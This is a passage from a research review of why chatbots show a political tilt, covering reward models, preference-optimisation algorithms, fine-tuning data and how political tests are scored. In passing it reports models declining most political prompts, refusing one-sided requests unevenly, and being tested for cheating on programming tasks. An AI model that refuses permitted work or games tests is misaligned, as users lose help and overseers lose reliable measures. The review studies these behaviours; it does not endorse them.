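| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Climate change is in the middle of the last column, and its adjustment is too small to distinguish from zero. It should be near the top if truth-trained models leaned left because they had learned to respect scientific consensus. The largest lean is on labour unions, where the main disputes are about interests and values. On the death penalty, truth training favoured the right. The ordinary reward models do lean furthest left on climate, but they were trained to reward many things besides truth.

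A lean on settled factual questions doesn't extend evenly to contested policy. It disappears or reverses on taxation, and the regression gives no separate figure for abortion.

Another possible explanation is that the lean was already in Pythia, whose pretraining text had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among those that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training for truth may only have carried that lean into the scores. Larger models absorb more from their pretraining text, which would also explain why they leaned further. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining likewise grows with model size. Training the same Pythia models to prefer something unrelated to truth, such as the tidier of two sentences, and checking whether they still lean left would help to decide between the explanations. Fulay and colleagues leave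 open whether truth produces more tilt than other objectives would.

Later work only partly supports the pattern. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that larger chat models lean further toward the libertarian left on the Political Compass, but it warns that small models give unreliable answers, which pull their scores toward the centre. Larger models may therefore seem to lean further left partly because they answer more consistently.

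Elle's study of seven open reward models, two of which appear to be ones Fulay and colleagues tested, is more of a challenge to this argument. Elle turned each model's scores into a distribution of answers to 493 American survey questions and compared it with the answers of 60 social groups. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education, groups not usually associated with progressive politics. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matches.

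The two methods measure different things, though. A reward model that scores every option about equally will resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, whatever that group's politics. The same model could still give slightly higher scores to left-leaning statements in paired comparisons. Elle's result is a good reason to doubt that reward models reflect the views of the left as a social group, but it doesn't overturn the finding from the paired statements.

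### Can averages support a "must"?

Hagendorff also appeals to research on left-wing and right-wing people and governments. He reports that left-leaning people score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that Machiavellian traits are more common on the right. Left-led governments tend to reduce inequality and spend less on the military. In the United States, liberal state governments are associated with longer life expectancy. He grants that these patterns aren't universal and calls another finding, on carbon emissions, tentative.

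Even if all these findings are right, an average difference between two groups of governments doesn't establish which side a chatbot should take on a particular bill. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Hagendorff judges the two sides by ethical theories that prioritise harm reduction, distributive justice and the reduction of structural violence, and governments that redistribute income will naturally do well on distributive justice. A conservative who also wanted to prevent harm could choose public debt, violent crime or military deterrence as criteria and get a different ranking.

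Existing models vary more than they would if alignment goals always produced a left lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), judges classified 80.8% of GPT's responses as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned conservative on war and military topics but liberal on criminal justice. Törnberg and Schimmel moved models to the right by presenting the person asking as a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. These shifts came from changing the prompt, without retraining the models to be less honest or more harmful.

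Hagendorff could reply that a model that doesn't lean left isn't properly aligned. That would make the claim true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

### A differently worded goal

His comment seems to have drawn no direct published reply. The nearest thing to an answer in principle came out a few months before it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a goal that doesn't mention harm at all. For each possible answer, researchers would survey people on every side of an issue and ask whether the answer includes a fair representation of their view. The model should then give the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. In symbols, it chooses the answer a that maximises

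min over sides s of A(a, s)

where A(a, s) is the share of side s that approves. If 85% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 65% of each side approve of another, the second wins because its lowest approval is higher.

This meets Hagendorff's charge of relativism better than he allows, since an answer can describe a view fairly and still report that the evidence is against it. But people who hold the view might not approve of such an answer. In that case the rule would reward leaving the evidence out, and honesty and neutrality would conflict, as he says. The conflict should be worst on questions like vaccine safety and mildest on questions like tax rates. The definition comes with the caveat that it won't always give an ideal result.

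Some evidence suggests that users want more neutral answers. Harrison (2025) describes research by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as slanted to the left. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical test of whether a political tilt is inevitable. The researchers trained a model to treat the two sides alike. They targeted covert political bias, which means treating matching topics unequally without openly stating a view. For instance, when they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity, it wrote a long one, but it declined to make a blanket attack on Islam.

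One test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each pair, a judge model checks whether the two replies differ in rhetoric, for example by hedging only one side's successes, and scores how directly each reply helps with the request. Both scores matter because a model could look balanced by evading every question, or helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names.

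The training used about 500 prompts for each aim. On open prompts such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", another model had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. The reward for a new answer was

reward = balance × helpfulness

with balance worth 4 points midway between the two spun answers, 2 points a step to either side, and 1 point at the extremes. Helpfulness was worth 3 points for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken reply. A balanced, substantive answer therefore earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a substantive but heavily slanted one 3. The other prompts asked how good or how bad something was, and the reward there depended only on helpfulness.

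Phan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, using low-rank adaptation.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of rhetoric between paired topics | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on those topics | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on a separate public test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on that public test | 4% | 0% |
| Policy preferences (negative is left) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

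The first two results beat every leading model the researchers tested, though the size of the gain depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, balance rose only from 20.6% to 45.2%. Prompting alone improved balance much less. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a published instruction to be even-handed, its balance score rose by about 12 points and its helpfulness fell by about 12.

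The last row matters most for Hagendorff's claim. It is based on choices between pairs of policies, placed on a scale built from the simulated preferences of American politicians and parties, with Bernie Sanders at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The training targeted rhetoric and helpfulness, but the model's policy preferences also moved about three points toward the centre, while remaining on the left. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, so a commercial assistant can land to the right of the midpoint, though Grok scored only 53% for even-handedness.

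One measure of fairness improved after the model was politically balanced. The researchers used forced choices to estimate how the model traded off lives in different groups. The original model valued the lives of every non-white group well below white lives, typically by a factor of about 38 (converted from the published average). After balancing, the factor was about 3. Forced choices are a crude measure, but the result is some evidence against the idea that left-wing policy views and fair treatment necessarily go together, since the original model was both further left and less egalitarian.

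The main results don't test factual accuracy or whether the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The reward gave the model an incentive to stop refusing requests for one-sided arguments, and on the public test it did stop. Hagendorff could fairly call that a loss of harmlessness. Phan and colleagues also accept part of his case, since they want to keep consensus positions and count false balance (presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus) as bias. Their results make strong covert bias look avoidable, but they don't yet show that a model can be neutral, harmless and honest at once.

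### What a right-leaning fine-tune should cost

Hagendorff's argument can be tested on models fine-tuned left and right. If honesty and harmlessness pull a model left, then fine-tuning it to the right should reduce them more than fine-tuning it to the left. A fair comparison would divide each copy's loss in honesty or harmlessness by how far its political stance moved. Suppose both copies move 40 points on a political scale, and the right-trained copy drops six points on a truthfulness test while the left-trained copy drops two. The right-trained copy would then have lost three times as much truthfulness per point of political movement.

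The choice of training text could decide the outcome. A right-leaning set full of vaccine denial will produce a less truthful model, and so would a left-leaning set full of false claims about nuclear power. Researchers would have to remove checkable falsehoods from both sets and make them equally partisan. They would also have to train another copy on balanced political text, because any fine-tuning may weaken a chatbot's refusals. If the right-trained copy still lost more alignment than the left-trained one, that would be good evidence for Hagendorff's argument, but if the gap disappeared, it would mean the falsehoods had caused the damage.

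Fulay and colleagues' topic results suggest that how much political fine-tuning reduces a model's honesty depends on the topic. Truth training gave slightly higher scores to right-leaning statements on taxes, so fine-tuning a model to favour tax cuts should reduce its honesty little or not at all, while fine-tuning it to oppose labour unions should reduce it more. This assumes that political training also affects honesty, which their experiment didn't test.

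Nobody seems to have published the full comparison. Rozado, Chen and colleagues, and Agiza and colleagues all trained opposite copies but concentrated on political scores. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes closer, since it compares copies trained on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics and scores their answers about food from scientifically rigorous to credulous. A test of harmlessness would have to add dangerous or abusive requests. A prompting experiment provides one small hint. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for answers with a subtle right-wing spin, it refused or spun them the other way 1.9% of the time, mostly on race and identity, and it never did so for left-wing spin. Three other leading models almost never resisted in either direction.

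## The case that the algorithm and the starting point shape the result

The first two explanations trace the tilt to something people supplied. According to the third, a company could train two models on the same data and get chatbots with different political tilts, depending on the algorithm it used and how each model would have answered before that training.

Most of the evidence concerns preference optimisation, where developers can choose among several algorithms that use the same pairs of answers in different ways.

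### Three ways to learn from pairs of answers

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains a chatbot using a reward model. The chatbot writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its loss is β · KL(p ‖ p₀) minus the average reward, which is the objective from the first section with its sign reversed. PPO has two starting points. One is p₀, the chatbot before this stage, and the other is the language model the reward model was built from. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model can inherit biases from that language model.

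Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. In the exact solution to PPO's problem, the new probability of an answer is proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β). They solved this for the reward:

r = β · log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + a term shared by all answers to x

The chatbot's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. When Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the usual formula for the chance that one answer beats another, the shared term cancelled and left the DPO loss that Agiza and colleagues used in *PoliTune*. In short form it is

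L = −log σ(β · d)

where d is how much more the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since the start of training than that of the rejected answer.

DPO trains a chatbot on a fixed set of answers, while PPO trains it on answers it writes during training. Lambert treats this difference as central. If a chatbot never writes an answer opposing immigration, PPO has no such answer to reward.

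DPO rewards a change relative to p₀, so the preferred answer can become more likely than it was and still be less likely than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training the preferred answer was the likelier of the two, per token, in only about half of the training pairs. Their own method drops p₀:

L = −log σ( (β/|y₊|) · log p(y₊ | x) − (β/|y₋|) · log p(y₋ | x) − γ )

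Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win.

### Swapping the labels

Consider a question with only two possible answers, "support" and "oppose". Let z be the log-odds of support, meaning the logarithm of p(support)/p(oppose). It is zero when the model is evenly split and positive when support is likelier. Let z₀ be its value before training. When support is preferred, d in the DPO loss is simply z − z₀, and when opposition is preferred its sign is reversed. The two losses are

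L(support preferred) = −log σ(β(z − z₀))

L(oppose preferred) = −log σ(−β(z − z₀))

These are mirror images around z₀: a copy that has moved up by some distance under the first loss has the same loss as a copy that has moved down by that distance under the second. The slopes show how hard each loss pushes on z:

push toward support = β · σ(−β(z − z₀))

push toward opposition = β · σ(β(z − z₀))

At the start z equals z₀, so both pushes are β/2, whatever the model's opinion.

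But equal and opposite changes in log-odds produce mirror-image answers only when the model starts at 50%. Suppose a model supports immigration 80% of the time, so its starting log-odds, z₀, are about 1.39. Training raises the log-odds by 1 in one copy and lowers them by 1 in another. The first copy now supports immigration 92% of the time, and the second still supports it 60% of the time. The second has moved further from its baseline but is also further from its target, so training looks more effective on the second copy if we measure displacement and on the first if we measure proximity. If the model had started at 50%, the copies would have ended at 73% and 27%.

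The same holds for PPO's exact solution, which moves z up or down from z₀ by the difference in reward divided by β. PPO's first push on z is

p(support) · p(oppose) · (difference in reward)

which is also equal in both directions, but shrinks when the model nearly always gives the same answer. The product of the two probabilities is 0.16 for a model that supports immigration 80% of the time and about 0.01 for one that supports it 99% of the time.

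SimPO's loss has no z₀, so nothing in it favours the position a model already holds, and for two answers of equal length the mirror point is z = 0. With one-token answers, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, training toward opposition at first pushes the 80% model about ten times harder than training toward support. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so for answers of several hundred tokens the two pushes are nearly equal unless the total log-probabilities differ greatly.

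Real chatbots can also decline to take sides, which changes the result for DPO. Suppose a model is neutral in 80% of its answers, supportive in 16% and opposed in 4%. Training multiplies the weight of the preferred stance by eight, divides the weight of the rejected one by eight, and leaves the neutral weight alone. After rescaling the shares to add up to 100%, the copy trained to support is supportive 61% of the time, while the copy trained to oppose is opposed only 28% of the time. The supportive share rose by 45 points and the opposed share by 24, even though the multipliers were the same. Training a real network doesn't adjust stances this directly, but the example shows how an algorithm that treats left and right identically can still produce a larger shift toward the stance that was already more common in a model's answers.

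### Where the starting point comes from

Bhatia and colleagues measured both the models' initial stances and how those stances shifted. They selected 550 questions about values from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. The questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives a stance distribution, such as 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% oppose. To check the estimates, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

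They tracked the distributions with two measures:

- Drift magnitude is the share of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its share at the beginning. If support rises from 30% to 50%, the magnitude is 0.20.
- Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that pass before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level, within the 95% confidence interval. A drift time of 0.10 means that the first tenth of training was enough.

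The researchers took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama-3 and two from Qwen-3, and fine-tuned each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains conversations between real people and GPT-3.5, and they trained on about 256,000 English examples from it. Alpaca, which Chen and colleagues also used, supplied about 47,000 training examples, most written by an older OpenAI model.

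Training on WildChat and Alpaca changed the models' political answers in different ways, though nobody compiled either dataset to teach political views. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. After training on Alpaca, the same model's supportive answers rose by 0.15 and its neutral ones hardly changed. On the other topics too, models trained on WildChat were more neutral and those trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

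So far this favours the data explanation, but it also shows that a dataset's purpose is a poor guide to its political effect. WildChat's neutrality comes largely from GPT-3.5's refusals to answer. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Alpaca's supportive answers may help explain why it moved Llama-2 to the left in Chen and colleagues' control run. Several of Bhatia and colleagues' topics, such as climate action and progressive economic policy, are left-wing causes, so a habit of agreeing with whatever a question names would look like a left-wing tilt.

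The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models, using two standard preference sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. The models' stances mostly stayed close to where supervised fine-tuning had left them. On abortion, for instance, UltraFeedback raised support by 0.05 under PPO, 0.07 under DPO and 0.11 under SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to what they call a low value gap, meaning that the two answers in a pair usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so learning to prefer one teaches the model little about values.

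They describe the drift as minimal, but some of their own figures are larger than that. On climate change, the same UltraFeedback pairs raised support by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, but by 0.01 under DPO. Pairs that barely differ in values can evidently produce a noticeable shift with one algorithm and almost none with another.

### Opposite labels on the same answers

Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference sets. To widen the gap between the answers, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write two answers to each prompt, one supporting a stated value and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred in one run and the opposing answer as preferred in the other.

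The table shows the average drift magnitude over all 11 topics, calculated from the researchers' published figures. A higher number means a larger shift toward the preferred stance. The published magnitudes for Qwen after Alpaca are identical to Llama's, evidently because of a copying error, so the table omits them.

| Model and earlier fine-tuning | Algorithm | Rise in support, when support is preferred | Rise in opposition, when opposition is preferred |
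|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | PPO | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | DPO | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | SimPO | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | PPO | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | DPO | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | SimPO | 0.02 | 0.02 |

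According to the paper's summary, PPO largely preserves earlier values, DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly reverses others, and SimPO has modest effects. The averages show a less clear-cut pattern.

PPO hardly moved either model after WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty for moving away from p₀. But after Alpaca, PPO raised Llama's opposition by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did, and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. The paper describes a single penalty setting for its main PPO runs, so the penalty can't easily explain why the two starting points gave such different results. PPO's reliance on the model's own answers might explain it. The Alpaca-trained Llama must have opposed the topic in at least 14% of its answers on average, because DPO training toward support lowered its opposition by that much. PPO therefore had more opposing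 answers to reward than it would with a model that mostly answers neutrally.

The published example for DPO is Llama on immigration after WildChat. When support was preferred, it rose by 0.53. When opposition was preferred, the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. The main text instead reports the 0.46 as a rise in support, which would mean that training against immigration made the model more supportive of it. By the appendix's figures, the two runs shifted Llama by similar amounts, and averaged over all topics, Llama moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support. "Amplifies" and "only partly reverses" fit Qwen much better, since its average shift toward support was almost twice its shift toward opposition.

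Individual topics show the influence of the starting point more clearly. On abortion, Llama began at least 86% neutral, close to a central position, and DPO raised support by 0.84 in one run and opposition by 0.90 in the other, nearly the symmetry the derivation predicts. On the death penalty, training toward opposition raised it by 0.81, while training toward support raised it by only 0.30. Training Qwen against climate action lowered its support by 0.37 but raised its opposition by only 0.08, because most of the lost support shifted to neutrality.

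Support and opposition do not always correspond to left and right, since support for the death penalty is usually right-wing. Seven of the 11 topics have fairly clear left and right sides: abortion, climate action, economic and social policy, immigration, labour rights, gender and LGBTQ+ rights, and the death penalty. When support for the death penalty is counted as right-wing, DPO shifts Llama by an average of 0.62 to the left and 0.54 to the right on these topics, and Qwen by 0.55 and 0.24. Both models had been trained on WildChat, then on the same preference pairs with the same loss. Qwen's much larger imbalance must therefore come from the model itself or from how the WildChat training had affected it.

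The smaller imbalance that both models share could still come from the data. One sample answer against climate action only warns about lost jobs and higher costs and asks for a balanced approach. If many right-leaning answers were this mild, a model could imitate them perfectly and still be labeled neutral. Swapping the labels doesn't fix this, because both runs use the same answers.

The remaining topics also show a flaw in the measure. For family values, the "opposing" answers were supposed to defend traditional families, but GPT-4o judged whether a reply supported "family and relationship values" in general, so a reply praising traditional marriage could count as supportive. Training on the "opposing" answers raised Llama's measured support by 0.18.

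The comparison between algorithms is also weakened by a difference in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Bhatia and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 they used for PPO and SimPO. They followed published recommendations for each method, so the results are relevant to developers who do the same. But we can't tell from these results how much of the difference between DPO and SimPO comes from the loss function. Comparing opposite directions under one algorithm avoids this problem.

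### Why reversals stay partial

Bhatia and colleagues explain their DPO results partly by saying that the gradient is strongest when the preferred answer is already likely under the reference model. The two-answer derivation contradicts this, since the gradient on the log-odds initially has size β/2 for every starting point. The general gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give also contradicts it. That gradient gives a pair more weight the more the changes since p₀ favor the rejected answer over the preferred one, and at the start every pair has a weight of one half. The change to the network's parameters can still vary from pair to pair, but the DPO loss does not itself favor answers that are already likely.

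The distance a model has to travel is a better explanation. In the two-answer case, a model that starts on the wrong side must cover the whole distance from z₀ to zero before the preferred answer becomes the likelier one. By then the loss has fallen to

−log σ(β · |z₀|)

The log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 30. With β at 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to about 0.05 before the ranking flips. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a general version of this result. It finds that the pairs a DPO-trained model ranks correctly tend to be those the reference model already ranked correctly, and that hard-to-learn pairs are much longer than easy ones. Political fine-tuning could therefore lower the loss a good deal and still leave many of the model's old preferences in place.

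The paper's account of β also runs opposite to the usual one. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to p₀. In the exact solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, a larger β does that, because it shrinks the effect of any reward. The two-answer case gives the same result. If a share q of the raters prefers support, the DPO loss is lowest at

z = z₀ + log(q / (1 − q)) / β

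If three in four raters prefer support, the best z is 11 above z₀ when β is 0.1, but only 2.2 above it when β is 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO's β in the usual way.

They do report a DPO experiment in which the model drifted more with a larger β, and that observation could be correct even if the explanation isn't. The labels in their synthetic data never disagree, so q is 1 and the formula gives no finite value for z. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so how far the model drifts depends on how fast and how long it trains. The initial gradient with respect to z has size β/2, so a larger β makes training faster at the start. This can't fully explain the result, because common optimisers rescale the gradients, which removes much of the difference in speed.

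SimPO's formula still applies half the maximum push when the preferred answer leads by the margin γ, although the researchers suggest that training nearly stops there. Beyond that point the push fades gradually, much as DPO's does. The low learning rate explains the small drifts at least as well. Meng and colleagues themselves list a small learning rate among the reasons SimPO stays close to its starting model without a penalty. But the learning rate doesn't explain why SimPO moved the WildChat models toward support and not toward opposition. That might be because the opposing answers were mild, or because of the effect of a neutral majority on a rare stance.

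### Drifting back toward pretraining

DPO and PPO keep a chatbot close to the model it was just before preference optimisation. Some researchers think it also stays close to what it learned from its pretraining text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a file compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them together with limited capacity. They prove, under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, that adding a small new dataset worsens the compression of each older dataset by an amount inversely proportional to the older dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, adding new data harms the fit to the fine-tuning set about 1,000 times as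 much as the fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem has two practical consequences. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the farther a model has moved from that distribution during fine-tuning, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

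To test resistance, the researchers saved versions of three Llama models at successive points in supervised fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This is weaker evidence of resistance than the 27 results suggest, because the two directions use different text. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

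The rebound tests are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but fell faster under negative training and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. In further tests, the rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

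Neither test involved politics, and elasticity wouldn't always favour the same political side. In Rozado's 2025 measurements, base models leaned mildly left and chatbots leaned further left. If elasticity applies to political views, a small right-leaning dataset should at first move such a chatbot easily, because the chatbot would be returning toward the base model. Once it passes the base model's position, resistance should slow it down. A left-leaning dataset would meet resistance from the start. To test this, researchers would have to measure the base model, the chatbot and several points along each political fine-tune, because the final score alone wouldn't show whether the speed changed.

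*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a paper on safety training, builds on this idea. It identifies examples with large gradients, where the desired answer is far from what the aligned model would say, as the most likely to make a model return to its pretrained behaviour. If this also holds for politics, a few sharply partisan answers could undo more of a chatbot's earlier training than a larger number of mild ones.

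Evidence from Gemini, a large commercial model, points to supervised fine-tuning, an intermediate stage of training, as a source of the model's behavior. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post, researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the finished models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe replies, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

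They didn't measure political tilt either. But their result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values and that later stages usually don't change them. The result also limits the third position. In the controlled test, preference algorithms differed greatly in how they handled pairs of strongly opposed answers, but if developers' real preference data contain few such pairs, the choice of algorithm may have had little effect on the tilt of existing chatbots.

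Supporters of the data explanation can also reply that a starting point is only the result of earlier data. WildChat made Bhatia and colleagues' models neutral, and the conversations in WildChat were neutral because GPT-3.5 had learned to refuse. Following the chain back far enough might always lead to something people supplied. That would preserve the claim that tilt originates in data, but a chatbot's tilt would then depend on every dataset in its history and on how much of each one the later algorithms preserved, so nobody could predict it by counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the latest dataset.

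A political tilt might also be hard to remove by editing the fine-tuning set. A follow-up post from the same Google DeepMind team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the supervised data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include negative emotion and confusion about dates, which have little to do with politics. If political tilt behaves the same way, a developer could delete every openly left-leaning answer from the fine-tuning set and still end up with a left-leaning chatbot.

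## Whether the tests detect changed views or changed answering habits

All three positions rely on test scores that change after training. A changed score could mean that the model now takes a different side, or that it agrees more readily, declines less often, or is more likely to answer as if a conservative were asking. Training on non-political text, such as film reviews or mathematics, could change those habits too.

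A changed view here means that a model's answers favor a different side than before, and still do when the wording, the answer format and the person asking change. The term needn't imply that the model believes anything.

### Political and non-political training text

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, compared political with non-political training text. They took four small chat models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3) and fine-tuned eight copies of each, one for each of these datasets:

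| Task | Non-political text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled by sentiment | News articles, labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | American voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

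The researchers gave the Political Compass test to every original model and every fine-tuned copy, using ten phrasings of the prompt and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. This should have produced 2,880 results, but they discarded the tests in which a copy couldn't answer every proposition, which left 2,693.

Fine-tuning significantly changed every model's scores on both axes, except Falcon's on the economic axis. But political text was no more likely to cause a significant shift than non-political text. For each kind of text, there are 32 comparisons between a fine-tuned copy and its original, counting each axis separately. By the published percentages, 26 showed a significant shift after non-political training and 24 after political training. Kamal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the models' scores whatever the content of the training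 text.

Some of the shifts are hard to interpret as changes of opinion. On a scale from −10 to 10, training on mathematics moved Llama's economic score by 3.2 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Training Mistral to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.3 points.

But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a count of significant shifts doesn't measure their size or direction. When Kamal and colleagues compared the political copy with the non-political copy for each task, the two differed on the social axis at the 1% significance level in 12 of the 15 comparisons listed. Content did affect the models' scores, but not in a consistent direction. Training on the same news articles moved Gemma's economic score 1.5 points one way and Mistral's 3.3 points the other.

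This is probably because the political texts didn't take one side. The news articles came from left, right and centre, and the models had to label an article's leaning rather than write in its voice. Only the voter conversations had a known tendency, since they reduced the voters' support for the right. Kamal and colleagues' study therefore tests whether text about politics shifts scores more than other text does. Its results don't contradict the paired experiments, which found that text arguing for one side shifts a model toward that side.

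Their results do create a problem for anyone comparing the two directions. Suppose any fine-tuning has a general effect G on the score, in addition to the effect of the political content. With left as negative, the copies score

left copy = baseline + G − P(left)

right copy = baseline + G + P(right)

where each P is the size of the political effect. The gap between the copies is P(left) + P(right), so G cancels and the steerability claim is safe. The neutrality claim depends on how far each copy moved from the baseline, and there G doesn't cancel. If G is 1 and both political effects are 3, the left copy moves two points and the right copy moves four. A researcher would conclude that the model is easier to push right, when the imbalance came from fine-tuning as such. This could be why Chen and colleagues' copies of Llama-2 moved further left than right on the Compass.

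Subtracting the shift of a non-political copy would correct for G if G stayed the same from one setup to another. It may not, since the effect of fine-tuning on Gemma and Mistral depended on which of the ten phrasings the researchers used.

A greater readiness to agree could be part of G. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the Compass's 62 propositions by hand and found that agreement is right-wing on 36, left-wing on 20 and neither on six. If "agree" counts as one point, a model that agrees with everything scores

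(36 − 20) / 62 ≈ 0.26

to the right of centre, without any political leaning. This habit can't explain why ordinary chatbots score on the left of the Compass, because it pushes them the other way.

### Models that decline to answer

The Compass offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no way to decline. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models reply in their own words instead. They wrote 105 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion, patriotism and gun control, and had eight experts and peers review them. As reference points, they also fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative copy of both GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model. The two original models and four copies each responded to every statement 105 times, and another language model sorted the replies into four grades of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

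| Model | Original declined | Liberal copy declined | Conservative copy declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

A change this large can distort a political score, moving it even when the balance between left-leaning and right-leaning answers stays the same. Suppose a model declines 92% of the time, leans left in 6% of its replies and leans right in 2%. On Chen and colleagues' scale, which counts neutral replies as zero, it scores −0.04. If fine-tuning only teaches the model to answer every question, with the same three-to-one balance, 75% of its replies lean left and 25% lean right, and it scores −0.50.

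Wachter and colleagues separate the two things with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams and questionnaires. Simple scoring gives every item the same weight. Item response theory estimates from the pattern of answers how informative each item is, and places the items and the respondents on one scale. In the first stage, the probability that a model declines an item is

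P(decline) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

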